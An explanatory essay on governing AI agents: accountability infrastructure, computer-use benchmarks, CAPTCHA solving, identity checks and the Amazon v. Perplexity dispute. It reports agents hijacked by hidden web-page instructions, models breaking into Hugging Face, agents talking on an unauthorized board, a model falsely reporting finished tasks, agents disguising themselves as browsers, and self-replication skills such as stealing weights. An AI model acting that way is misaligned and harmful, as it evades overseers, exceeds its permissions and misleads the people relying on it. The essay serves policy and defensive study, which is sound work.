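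His reasoning now supports early work on agents less than it did then. He noted that the average value of *c* across all kinds of AI progress must be zero, since speeding up everything by a day only brings the future a day closer. Neglected areas have a higher *c* than average because they can expand easily later, while heavily funded areas have a lower one. Agents were neglected in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI, Google, Visa, Mastercard and Shopify are all building for them. With *v* at 2, early work on agents is net beneficial only if *c* is above 0.5, and it is hard to see why it would still be that high.

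The idea of using something up also fits infrastructure badly. Shopify needed to write its checkout tools only once, so in a sense that work is done and cannot surprise anyone later. But the tools give agents standing access, and agents need both ability and access to have large effects. If they already have access, the effects arrive as fast as developers improve the models. If ability comes first, the effects arrive only as fast as people open their services, which they can do gradually and can stop after a bad incident. People therefore have more control when ability comes first, unless agents have become so useful that everyone opens their services at once.

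An older dispute over computing power raises the same issue. Opponents of a pause on training large models warn that chip factories would keep running, leaving developers with enough hardware for a huge leap when the pause ended, a problem known as compute overhang. Christiano finds this kind of argument persuasive. He suggested that the world would have been safer if humanity had built GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on more and worse computers, because further progress would have been too expensive to come quickly.

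Critics reply that demand for AI now funds much of the new hardware, so a pause would slow hardware production too. They also object to treating the overhang as a decisive argument. They consider it a side effect of a pause and think anyone who raises it should show that it outweighs the direct benefit of more time.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, but still thinks people should try to gain the ability to slow AI down. He worries more about algorithms than about chips. By one estimate he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith expects this progress to slow during a pause, because researchers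 would have less computing power for experiments.

The critics' reply holds for a ban on agents. If nobody could sell shopping agents, Visa and Shopify would have little reason to build for them, and access would not accumulate during the ban. But Aguirre's proposal leaves weak agents on sale, so the demand that critics expect a pause to remove would remain.

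## The case for building controls into the infrastructure now

As long as weak agents stay on sale, shops and banks will have reasons to build ways for them to use their services. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wants people to use that work to make agents accountable. He and his co-authors begin their argument with a limit on what training an agent can do.

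### What training leaves out

If a developer trained an agent to follow instructions perfectly and a user told it to defraud a shop, the agent would be working as designed, but the shop still wouldn't know whom to pursue. Chan and colleagues point out that alignment techniques, which shape how a model behaves, cannot assure the people dealing with an agent that some human will answer for it. These techniques also don't give anyone a way to claim compensation. Attackers can hijack an honest user's agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, so a company may want guarantees from outside the agent, such as certification or insurance, before trusting it with valuable work.

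One proposal is agent infrastructure, which acts on agents from outside, as traffic lights act on drivers. Roads usually need driver training as well, but traffic lights stay in place when the driver changes. In principle, an agent's successor would likewise inherit the external controls along with the agent's access.

The proposal covers nine kinds of infrastructure that serve three functions. Attribution establishes which agent acted and who is behind it, interaction shapes how an agent deals with others, and response addresses harm.

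| Function | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a person or company |
| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and withdraws claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify one running copy of an agent and point to information about it |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic apart from other traffic |
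| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag an agent's actions and let someone step in |
| Interaction | Communication between agents | Carries messages under common rules |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements, for example by holding money in escrow |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harm, including reports from other agents |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo what an agent did |

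An oversight layer helps the company that installs it even if nobody else has one, while an agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues take no position on what to build first. They describe infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, and do not claim that it solves the problem alone. For example, a system that traces a fraudulent order to a customer does not decide whether the customer, the developer or the shop should bear the loss.

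### Letting agents in and keeping a way to shut them out

An agent channel can both help agents and restrain them. A booking site such as Airbnb could give agents their own entrance, with simpler navigation and higher limits on how many requests they may send. Agents would use it because it was faster and more reliable. The site could require agents using the channel to have IDs, record what they do and apply rules for reversing mistaken bookings. In an emergency, it could close the channel while people kept booking by hand. Chan and colleagues give the example of a worm, a piece of text or an image that hijacks one agent and spreads to others. Some hospitals already keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks so that a break-in on one does not expose the rest.

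A channel that someone can close restrains agents only if they use it, and an agent that manages the ordinary website just as well has little reason to. Chan and colleagues therefore call the adoption of channels time-sensitive, since agents had difficulty with human interfaces in 2025 and could soon improve. Shopify's checkout test suggests that channels still had an advantage in 2026, although it was mostly speed. Sites can also push agents towards the channel by tightening limits on the ordinary website, but that slows down some people too.

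A channel that reassures shops will also bring in more agents, which Chan and colleagues want. They list unreliability and the lack of recourse among the barriers that could hold back useful agents, and they hope infrastructure will lower them. Someone who wants to restrict agents may see the same barriers as protection. Chan and colleagues reply that the barriers may not matter much to determined criminals, who don't need a shop to trust their agents or offer refunds. This is a good reply on deliberate misuse but a weaker one on inheritance, where the danger comes from an honest company's trusted agent after a change of model. In that case, the company's earlier reluctance would have limited what the new model could reach.

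*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a system's identifier change whenever the underlying model does, so that ChatGPT running on GPT-4 has a different identifier from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. A bank that read these IDs could treat a stronger model as a new customer, which it may not be able to do with a signed request alone. The scheme depends on operators keeping the information accurate, which they have not always done with similar documents. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its risks.

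### What companies have reason to build

In a post for GovAI that gives his own views rather than the organisation's, Chan argues that companies will build most agent infrastructure without being told to. Developers gain by offering users spending limits, previews of an agent's actions and undo functions. Websites gain from tools that keep out spam and let in paying customers' agents.

These incentives are imperfect even where they are strong. A company might set the default spending limit too high, or hide the undo function for some kinds of action. Chan and colleagues compare this to social media, where finer control over their feeds would please users but could reduce advertising revenue, and the major companies have not offered it. An AI company that earned money from purchases might be slow to help users limit them.

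Incentives are weakest for systemic risks, which few customers consider when they choose an agent. In Chan's example, a group of businesses all use the same company's agent to manage stock, and an attacker who hides instructions on one supplier's website could hijack all of their agents at once. Two kinds of infrastructure might help. One would pool anonymised records from many companies to spot signs of a large failure. The other, a circuit breaker, would temporarily restrict agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges halt trading during extreme price movements. Companies might build some of this to protect the industry's reputation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement to share information. But competitors may share less than a crisis would require.

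Chan gives governments a modest role for now. The only task that clearly needs them is letting businesses check the government IDs that people authorise their agents to present. Beyond that, he wants them to monitor. For instance, consumer agencies could test new agents, and other agencies could track how operators of critical infrastructure use them. If private provision failed, governments could regulate, bring companies together to agree standards, or set up trusted institutions to supply what was missing. He warns that governments may lack the technical ability to build infrastructure themselves, and that people may avoid a government system for fear of surveillance.

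Chan's financial precedents make waiting for evidence look risky, because in both cases the evidence was a disaster. The United States created its council for monitoring financial stability only after the 2008 crisis, and its securities regulator standardised circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. If agents improve gradually, small failures might give enough warning, but a much stronger successor could cause its first large failure while the monitoring data still described weak agents. Chan says that bringing companies together could be worthwhile even if private infrastructure is likely to be good enough, and it would be an inexpensive way to have a circuit breaker ready.

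*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of his predictions. It covers 30 prominent agents, using public information as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, and 20 supported MCP. Only seven published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Six made their traffic look like a person's, for example by presenting themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may have undocumented controls. Only four companies commented substantively on the entries.

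User controls and tool connections had spread much as Chan's analysis would suggest, but agent identification had not, even though he includes it among the things companies have reason to build. Websites want agents to identify themselves, but developers have to build this in, and an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Developers benefit from doing so mainly if websites offer identified agents something in return, such as a faster channel.

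### How far the work has got

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a review by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes Chan's three functions. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including Chan, contributed to it after a meeting in May. They found the most agreement on attribution, which developers increasingly handle by giving agents their own identity credentials. MCP, A2A and AP2 are becoming the layer companies rely on when their agents work with other organisations.

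The contributors judged infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm less mature. Most monitoring happens inside individual systems, although standards for recording agents' activity in a common form are emerging. A company may therefore notice that its own agent has gone wrong while nobody notices that a thousand companies' agents are going wrong in the same way. This is close to the shared risk that Chan thinks companies have least reason to manage. The protocols that give agents access are also more developed than the tools for limiting the damage if a successor misuses that access.

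These are expert judgements in a short passage of a document about research priorities, and no one measured maturity. The Singapore Consensus's remark that agents follow identification norms unevenly rests on Staufer and colleagues' index, so it isn't separate evidence. The Consensus's contributors also warn that agent providers may not agree on common standards, or may not follow them.

Even the agreement on attribution may be narrower than it sounds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) provisionally concludes that existing protocols and products do not close the legal attribution gap. A credential can show which agent placed an order and leave open who is liable for it. Interaction protocols let agents find each other, declare what they can do and exchange messages, but, in the words of *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), "coordination is not governance". That paper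 distinguishes the gaps that protocol extensions could fill from those that need a new layer.

### Agents that avoid the controls

A criminal running an agent has no reason to attach an ID to it. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent makes scam phone calls by creating sub-agents at several AI companies. If each sub-agent's ID pointed back to the agent that created it, police could find the user. But the user could choose companies that issue no IDs, or run the agents on a private computer. Chan and colleagues would therefore place the requirement on the telephone service, which could refuse to connect any agent without an ID.

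They extend this reply to other services. Websites could limit how fast visitors without IDs may act, and governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an AI system makes a large transaction. People who run their own agents would need an easy way to get an ID, or such rules would lock them out. The model is Let's Encrypt, which automated the certificates websites use for HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. HTTPS became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers and search engines favoured it. The authors concede that IDs cannot prevent all harm, since someone with a valid ID can buy goods for someone without one, as adults buy alcohol for minors.

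The reply works best where a few companies control a service that agents cannot do without. It works poorly on permissionless payment networks, where no operator can impose requirements. The 2024 proposal also called only for limited experiments and for services to keep admitting agents without IDs, partly because of the risks to privacy. The controls would therefore be largely voluntary, as they are under the standard in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which GovAI lists among Chan's publications. That standard lets a website publish its rules for agents in a file, but it deliberately leaves out enforcement because small sites could not afford it. A site that can enforce its rules would then only have to check whether an agent is following them, rather than guess at its intentions.

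The objection matters less when a company replaces the model behind a shopping agent, because the company has already adopted the controls. It is much stronger for agents run by criminals, or for models that leave the channels their developers gave them. Checking agents' IDs at the point of entry would probably have done little to stop the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### Trust that spreads to uncontrolled systems

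Controls could also lead people to trust systems that lack them. If people buy safely for years with agents that use capped card tokens, they may come to regard agent payments as safe in general, and might then accept a wallet that has no limits and no one to call when something goes wrong. Uncontrolled agents may also use the services built for controlled ones, since a shop's WebMCP tools do not by themselves require an ID.

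Chan and colleagues come closest to this worry when they discuss certification. Their example is TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices but often carried out no checks. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An agent's certificate could mislead in the same way, so they suggest oversight of certifiers and rules requiring them to disclose their methods. They also want certificates limited to claims that someone can verify, which may exclude a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

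HTTPS is a counterexample. Browsers began to warn people about sites without it, which made those sites look worse. Doing the same for agents would require companies in a position like the browsers' that were willing to warn people about uncontrolled agents or block those agents. Large shops and card networks could do this for purchases that pass through them, but no company has that position on a public blockchain.

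## Whether agents that operate ordinary screens need dedicated infrastructure

Channels and IDs for agents work best when agents use the interfaces that companies build for them. A computer-use agent can instead use the same pages, menus and buttons as a person. Some people therefore argue that agent infrastructure matters little. Almost every online service has a screen interface, so a model that could operate any screen could already access almost every service. Tool protocols would make its work faster and cheaper, but a strong successor could do the same things without them. If that is right, stopping shops from building for weak agents would sacrifice convenience for almost no gain in safety.

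An agent that operates a screen may even be able to do more than one that uses tools. An agent with a fixed list of tools can take only the actions somebody wrote a tool for, as *Programming with Pixels* (2025) argues about software engineering agents. A shop might offer agents tools for search and checkout but none for complaints, while its website has a contact form that anyone can fill in.

### Screenshot, decision, click

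A computer-use agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model a screenshot and the user's request, the model chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a word, and the harness carries it out. This repeats with a new screenshot each time until the model decides it has finished or runs out of steps. In OSWorld, a widely used test of such agents, models control a whole desktop with 11 basic operations, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting.

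*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes the loop with two rules. The agent π picks its next action from the task *q* and the history *h* of everything it has seen and done: *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *q*, *h*ₜ). The software *S* then turns its current state and that action into a new state and a new screenshot: (*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *S*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). When the agent moves from a spreadsheet to a bank's website, only *S* changes. Aggarwal and Welleck built programs for steering a camera through a simulated building and for marking objects in videos, had one agent design operate all of them by mouse and keyboard, and won prizes in four research competitions.

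Chen and colleagues note that a small error in an agent's click coordinates can press the wrong button, and that a short delay can mean the page has changed before the click lands. Each screenshot takes up roughly 2,000 tokens (the units of text or image that a model reads), so harnesses usually keep only the last few. Two years ago many models could not click precisely, so developers drew numbered labels over the buttons or used a second model to find them. Current models write the coordinates as text.

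### How well agents use a screen

In early 2025, OpenAI's first computer-use agent completed 38.1% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version of the test. These scores partly reflect skills other than operating a screen. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the original tasks need only typed commands in a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%.

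The tasks are also short, taking a person about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, replaced them with 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by reading a guide, using an old reimbursement website, finding receipts across an email account and a bank account, and reacting to a new email that changes the claim halfway through.

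The test has two scores, and they differ a great deal. Each job has about 27 checkpoints. The full score is the percentage of jobs in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, had a full score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per job. Steel.dev, which keeps a public table of results, listed these among the later ones in late November 2026:

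| Model | Full score | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers, at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | None listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, its developer, on a subset of the jobs |
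| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

Small differences in this table mean little because the companies used different versions of the jobs and different graders. But scores have clearly risen overall, and the agents are getting faster. OpenAI reports that in simulations, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per job, compared with about 75 for Sol.

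The way agents fail gives the sceptics some support, because a tool that replaces ten clicks with one call does not help an agent that has forgotten what the user wanted. In the June tests, the agents rarely had trouble with basic clicking or coding. Instead, they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed a message that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, or did not check their work. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing mistakes. Completion fell as the jobs got longer, and every model in that analysis scored zero on jobs of more than 163 minutes.

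But the test is weaker evidence about live websites, because XLANG Lab hosted its own copies of email, banking and other sites, partly to avoid the bot checks that real ones use. The agents also did much of their work without using the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to software, and Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen.

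### The same model with and without tools

A better comparison gives one model the same tasks twice, first with a screen alone and then with a screen and tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did this by adding 158 MCP tools to the original OSWorld. At every step the model could choose between a tool and an ordinary mouse or keyboard action. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes at least four actions on the screen or one tool call. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 309 of the tasks with two versions of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, one of which writes out its reasoning before it acts. Both studies allowed up to 50 steps.

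| Model | Success, screen alone | Success, screen and tools | Effort per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Jia and colleagues) | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 steps, then 20.1 with tools |
| OpenAI o3 (Jia and colleagues) | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 steps, then 32.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning (Fan and colleagues) | 30.5% | 34.5% | 313,000 input tokens, then 337,000 |
| Qwen, no reasoning (Fan and colleagues) | 25.4% | 19.5% | 287,000 input tokens, then 316,000 |

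The tools most helped o3, which could reason but was poor at using a screen. They helped Claude 4 Sonnet much less, because it was already fairly good at using one. Agent-S2.5, the strongest system Jia and colleagues tested, gained only 2.4 points. Sceptics would predict roughly this pattern, though being poor at using a screen did not guarantee a large gain. Qwen2.5-VL was about as weak as o3 without tools, but gained less than a point with them and took more steps.

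Models also have to use the tools. The reasoning version of Qwen called a tool on 55 of the 309 tasks, although 230 had a suitable one. The other version ignored tools, made up tool names, or reported that it had finished when it had not. When Fan and colleagues rewarded tool use in training, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the model used a tool rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve.

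Tools don't always save money either. Both versions of Qwen read more input per task with tools than without them. Fan and colleagues reduced the input mainly by keeping two old screenshots instead of four, and also by dropping those that followed successful tool calls. After retraining to work this way, the model solved 37.8% of tasks, against 33.0% for a version with the longer history, and used about half the input. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports that tools also generally increased token use on WebArena, a set of test websites, where only one of three agent frameworks took fewer steps with them.

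Aggarwal and Welleck provide the most direct evidence for the sceptics. They gave Google's Gemini Flash models the same operations through a screen and through text commands on four kinds of task. The scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the models scored higher through the screen on two of the four. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite results from the company NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did as well or better through screens. However, they built the screens in their own comparison specifically for agents. Their result suggests that a clear screen works about as well as a text interface, but a shop's cluttered website may not.

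Many agents also have a third route, the command line. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compares screen agents with command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals and checks for both. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent passed 48.2% with its original set of skills, which are prepared routines for particular programs, and 69.3% with an extended set. The researchers used the test's own checker to guide the extension, which may have inflated the last figure, but the improvement suggests that missing skills caused much of the original gap.

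Other comparisons show how little some tasks depend on either the screen or purpose-built tools:

- In *WeaveBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 without any view of the screen matched the same model with one on the original OSWorld tasks.
- In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), an agent with several ways of working scored 65.6% with the screen and 66.1% without it, although having the screen cut its steps by about 12%.
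- In *CUA-Universe* (2026), adding a command line to a screen let the researchers' own model solve 41 more of 244 tasks.
- In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), two agent set-ups that could not use MCP at all finished every run of the main experiment, a single software task, with ordinary command-line tools.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that command-line agents had a large advantage on phones, where they needed about half as many steps, but the researchers had chosen the 45 tasks to favour these agents.

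These results support a broader version of the sceptics' claim, that a capable agent can often manage with the tools people built for themselves, whether screens or command lines. But the command line mostly helps with files and programs on a computer the agent already controls. An online shop does not give visitors a command line, so an agent without special access has to use the shop's web pages. In Shopify's own test, described earlier, using the web pages was only slightly less reliable, but each checkout took more than twice as long.

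The Paypers reports that the payments company Crossmint has a toolkit for shopping agents that uses a shop's built-in checkout service or an agent commerce protocol where either exists, and browser automation otherwise. According to the company, automation can reach any site, but logins, pop-ups and bot checks often disrupt it, and each attempt is expensive.

Agents may not need a protocol to communicate with each other either. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board during a test in July, which suggests that capable agents can make their own channels.

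### What fewer steps are worth

Tools could matter a lot for weak agents and little for strong ones, as a simple calculation shows. If a task has *n* independent steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, then the chance of success is *pⁿ*. In a hypothetical case where tools cut a task from 30 steps to 5, the chance of success rises from *p*³⁰ to *p*⁵.

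| Chance of getting each step right | 30 steps on the screen | 5 steps with tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 74% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 99.5% |

Tools make the weakest agent about 14 times as likely to succeed, but they raise the strongest agent's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points. On these assumptions, the tools a shop builds for weak agents add almost nothing to what a strong successor could do by clicking.

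Dedicated tools regain their advantage on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per job in one of the OSWorld 2.0 runs. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right would finish a 318-step task 73% of the time. If tools cut the task to a sixth of that length, it would finish 95% of the time. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for a single purchase than for running a company's purchasing department for a day.

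Suppose the 30-step task also includes a credential check that the agent passes 5% of the time, perhaps because it occasionally finds a password in a file or persuades someone to approve. Even with a 0.999 chance of success on each other step, the agent's chance of finishing falls from 97% to about 5%. Tools hardly help, because 5% of 99.5% is still about 5%. If someone gives the agent a credential in advance, its chance returns to 97%. In this example, the credential adds about 92 points for the strong agent, compared with the 2.5 points that tools add when there is no credential check.

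The experiments above cannot confirm the second figure, because the researchers mostly removed this obstacle. The WeaveBench comparison dropped eight tasks that required credentials, and Jia and colleagues left out eight that used Google Drive. These comparisons also did not measure harm. An experiment that did would need to add the tools and the credentials one at a time.

### What the calculation leaves out

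The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong page can notice and go back, so success is more likely than *pⁿ* would give. But if it misreads a deadline at the start, it may do every later step perfectly and still fail. Most failures in OSWorld 2.0 look more like misreading a deadline than opening the wrong page, so cutting the number of clicks would probably help less than *pⁿ* implies.

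It also assumes that a tool call is as reliable as a click. In the Qwen tests, the reasoning version used tools on about half of the word-processing tasks and did worse there than with the screen alone, partly because it filled in the tool's settings wrongly. A faulty call can also do more damage than a faulty click. Chen and colleagues point out that one call to a program or a command line often carries more authority than one click, although it also tends to leave a clearer record.

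Jia and colleagues' averages allow a rough check. If Claude 4 Sonnet scored 40.1% over 24.7 equally reliable steps, it got each step right about 96% of the time and should have scored 48% over 20.1 steps. It scored 43.3%. The same calculation predicts 23% for o3, which scored 25.2%. The predictions are at least roughly right, though the averages include failed runs, which often continue until the step limit.

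Repeated attempts make a bigger difference. An agent with a 5% chance of passing a credential check has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries. The check therefore depends heavily on limiting attempts, as banks do when they lock an account after several wrong passwords. Repetition also matters for tasks without a check. A criminal whose agent succeeds 4% of the time would expect 40 successes from a thousand attempts, so tools that make each attempt cheaper can increase the total harm even if they don't change the success rate.

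A harmful task may also do serious damage without succeeding completely, as when an agent copies half of a company's customer records and then crashes. For such harm, the partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 may be a better guide than the full scores, and they are more than twice as high for most of the models listed above.

### Credentials that people hand over anyway

Sceptics of dedicated infrastructure reasonably argue that an agent doesn't need a wallet built for agents if its user leaves it in a browser already signed in to a bank, an email account and a shop with a saved card. Sites treat it as an ordinary customer, with the same access as its user. If governments banned agent wallets, some people would probably do this, and the agent might then have a full card number instead of a token with a spending limit.

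This reply weakens the case against agent payments more than it supports the claim that infrastructure adds little danger. An ordinary login often comes with further checks. For example, a bank may send a code to the customer's phone before a large payment, and somebody has to be there to read it. The newer arrangements are meant to work without anyone present. Once OpenAI lets users approve purchases in advance, a dot can spend up to its limit overnight, and so can any model that replaces the one the user approved.

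A company worried about inheritance should therefore review its agents' credentials before their tools. A stronger model gains little from searching the company's catalogue through WebMCP, because it could read much the same information on the web pages, but a standing key to the payment system gives it access that it could not get by operating the website, however skilfully. In an emergency, switching off a tool protocol may do little to stop a strong agent that can still sign in to the website, whereas cancelling its key or card would block it when that credential is checked.

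## How far CAPTCHAs, manual checkouts and identity checks limit automated harm

Cancelling a key works as well on a strong agent as on a weak one, but stronger agents can more easily get past much of the friction online. Companies slow automated visitors with puzzles, steps that take time or attention, and credential checks.

Puzzles such as CAPTCHAs depend on tasks that are easy for people and hard for software. Websites put them in front of sign-up, search or checkout to stop programs from opening thousands of fake accounts, copying protected content or filling forms with spam.

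Slow steps limit automated harm by adding time to every action. Filling in a checkout form takes a shopper a minute or two, which matters little for one order but a lot for ten thousand. Some companies add delays on purpose, for example by capping how many requests a visitor can send per minute or by holding large transfers overnight.

Credential checks include passwords and codes sent to a phone. Banks run a strict version, the know-your-customer (KYC) check, to confirm who someone is before giving them an account. Governments require it mainly to stop money laundering.

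### What puzzles still stop

Specialised software has been able to defeat CAPTCHAs for years. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of 1,400 people solving 14,000 puzzles with published figures for purpose-built solvers, which were usually faster and more accurate. Criminals without such software could pay people instead. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied services that passed puzzles to low-paid workers, and found prices of around a dollar per thousand puzzles.

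General-purpose agents took longer to catch up. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) tested them on 20 types of modern puzzle, such as sliding a piece into place or clicking icons in a given order. It left out older formats that simple software could already solve. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) ran a similar test with ten types, including the older distorted-text format. *Robot Visions* (2026) tried a solver built from free models on 500 live sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA.

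| Test | Solver | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, May 2025 | People | 93.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, May 2025 | OpenAI o3, the best agent | 40.0% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 90.0% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% |
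| *Robot Visions*, September 2026 | Free models | 92.6% of sessions |

The tests used different puzzles, so the rise from 40% to 90% is only a rough guide to progress. Song and colleagues' figures come from clean pages. Scores fell when the researchers surrounded the puzzle with clutter, and fell again when the agent also had to show a plausible sequence of clicks and drags. Even Opus 4.6 scored only 55.5% on one kind of icon puzzle. But that model was already several releases old by the autumn, and four of the eight models read every distorted text correctly.

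The cost of each success matters more to a criminal than the success rate. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average, and abuse is profitable when a success is worth more than that. Luo and colleagues list a cost of $66.40 for o3. Even if that covered all 225 of their puzzles, o3 cost about 30 cents per attempt and 74 cents per success. The workers Motoyama and colleagues studied charged about a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA. If a fake account were worth five cents, hiring those workers would have been profitable, but using o3 would not.

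Agents that can solve CAPTCHAs change little for criminals who could already pay others to solve them. The ability matters more if an agent acts without its developer's knowledge, because the agent no longer needs money and an account to hire solvers.

CAPTCHAs still discourage abuse that earns almost nothing per attempt, but they also stop some honest agents. OpenAI designed Operator, its early agent, to hand CAPTCHAs back to the user. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that human-verification checks have interrupted Meta's Muse at Walmart, a Meta retail partner that did not intend to stop it.

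*Robot Visions* concludes that verification based on the difficulty of a task is unlikely to become effective again. That seems right for the puzzles, but websites also detect bots in other ways. Google shows reCAPTCHA challenges more often to traffic that resembles automation, and the signals it uses to identify that traffic may remain useful after the challenges stop working.

### Steps that cost time or attention

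At the speeds Shopify measured, one agent running continuously could complete about 131 checkouts an hour through the web page and 350 with dedicated tools. But three copies of the agent could match the faster rate through the page. The slow page then adds only a small computing expense, whereas it was a real limit when each order took a person's time.

Delays that the service itself enforces hold up better. An overnight hold on a transfer lasts overnight for any model, and it gives the customer time to notice. Limits on actions per account also work on any model, as long as identity checks make new accounts hard to get. An attacker who wants to make 10,000 transfers in a day at a bank that allows ten per account needs 1,000 accounts. If an account costs a tenth of a cent because opening one only requires solving a puzzle, the total is $1. If each account needs a verified identity that costs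 $50 to fake or buy, the total is $50,000.

Other steps are meant to make a person think. An "Are you sure?" box does nothing if an agent clicks it and the person never sees it. Such steps currently catch many mistakes. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox* describes a Visa study of 22 models from 12 laboratories, in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, the agent bought something that did not match the customer's requirements, a mistake the customer would often have spotted at a manual checkout. This protection becomes less useful as agents make fewer mistakes, and it does little against an agent whose user wants to do harm.

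### Identity checks and agents that could support themselves

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a study of what an agent would need to survive without human help. *RepliBench* divides the problem into obtaining resources such as money and computing power, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there. The researchers built 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five models on them.

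RepliBench tests AI models on the skills they would need to copy themselves without human help. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and steal model weights from systems with simple security. They struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions.

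Ten tries is generous, so a bank that reviews applicants after two failed identity checks would be harder to pass than the score suggests. The researchers also noted that a person could help with the remaining steps, and an agent with money might be able to hire one.

Models have improved since then. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives success rates on self-replication tests of 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025, but describes a real attempt as unlikely to succeed. The overall rate can rise without identity checks becoming easier to pass, so this is weak evidence about KYC. A model that can break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, may not need to buy computing power.

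An identity check also verifies a customer once and gives little evidence of who uses the account later. JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer said in October 2026 that some agents move money by using customers' login details and reading the bank's screens, a method he called "not secure". Engadget reports that the bank blocks this where it can, and that he warned customers they might be responsible for an agent's mistakes.

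### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop that wants to refuse an agent using a real customer's account needs grounds other than identity. Amazon has tried several against Perplexity, an AI search company. The assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, can log in to a shopper's Amazon account, compare products and place orders.

In October 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising its Comet browser as ordinary Chrome and identify its agents. Perplexity replied in a blog post titled "Bullying is not innovation", arguing that an agent has the permissions of the user it acts for. Amazon sued on 4 November, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and on a similar California law.

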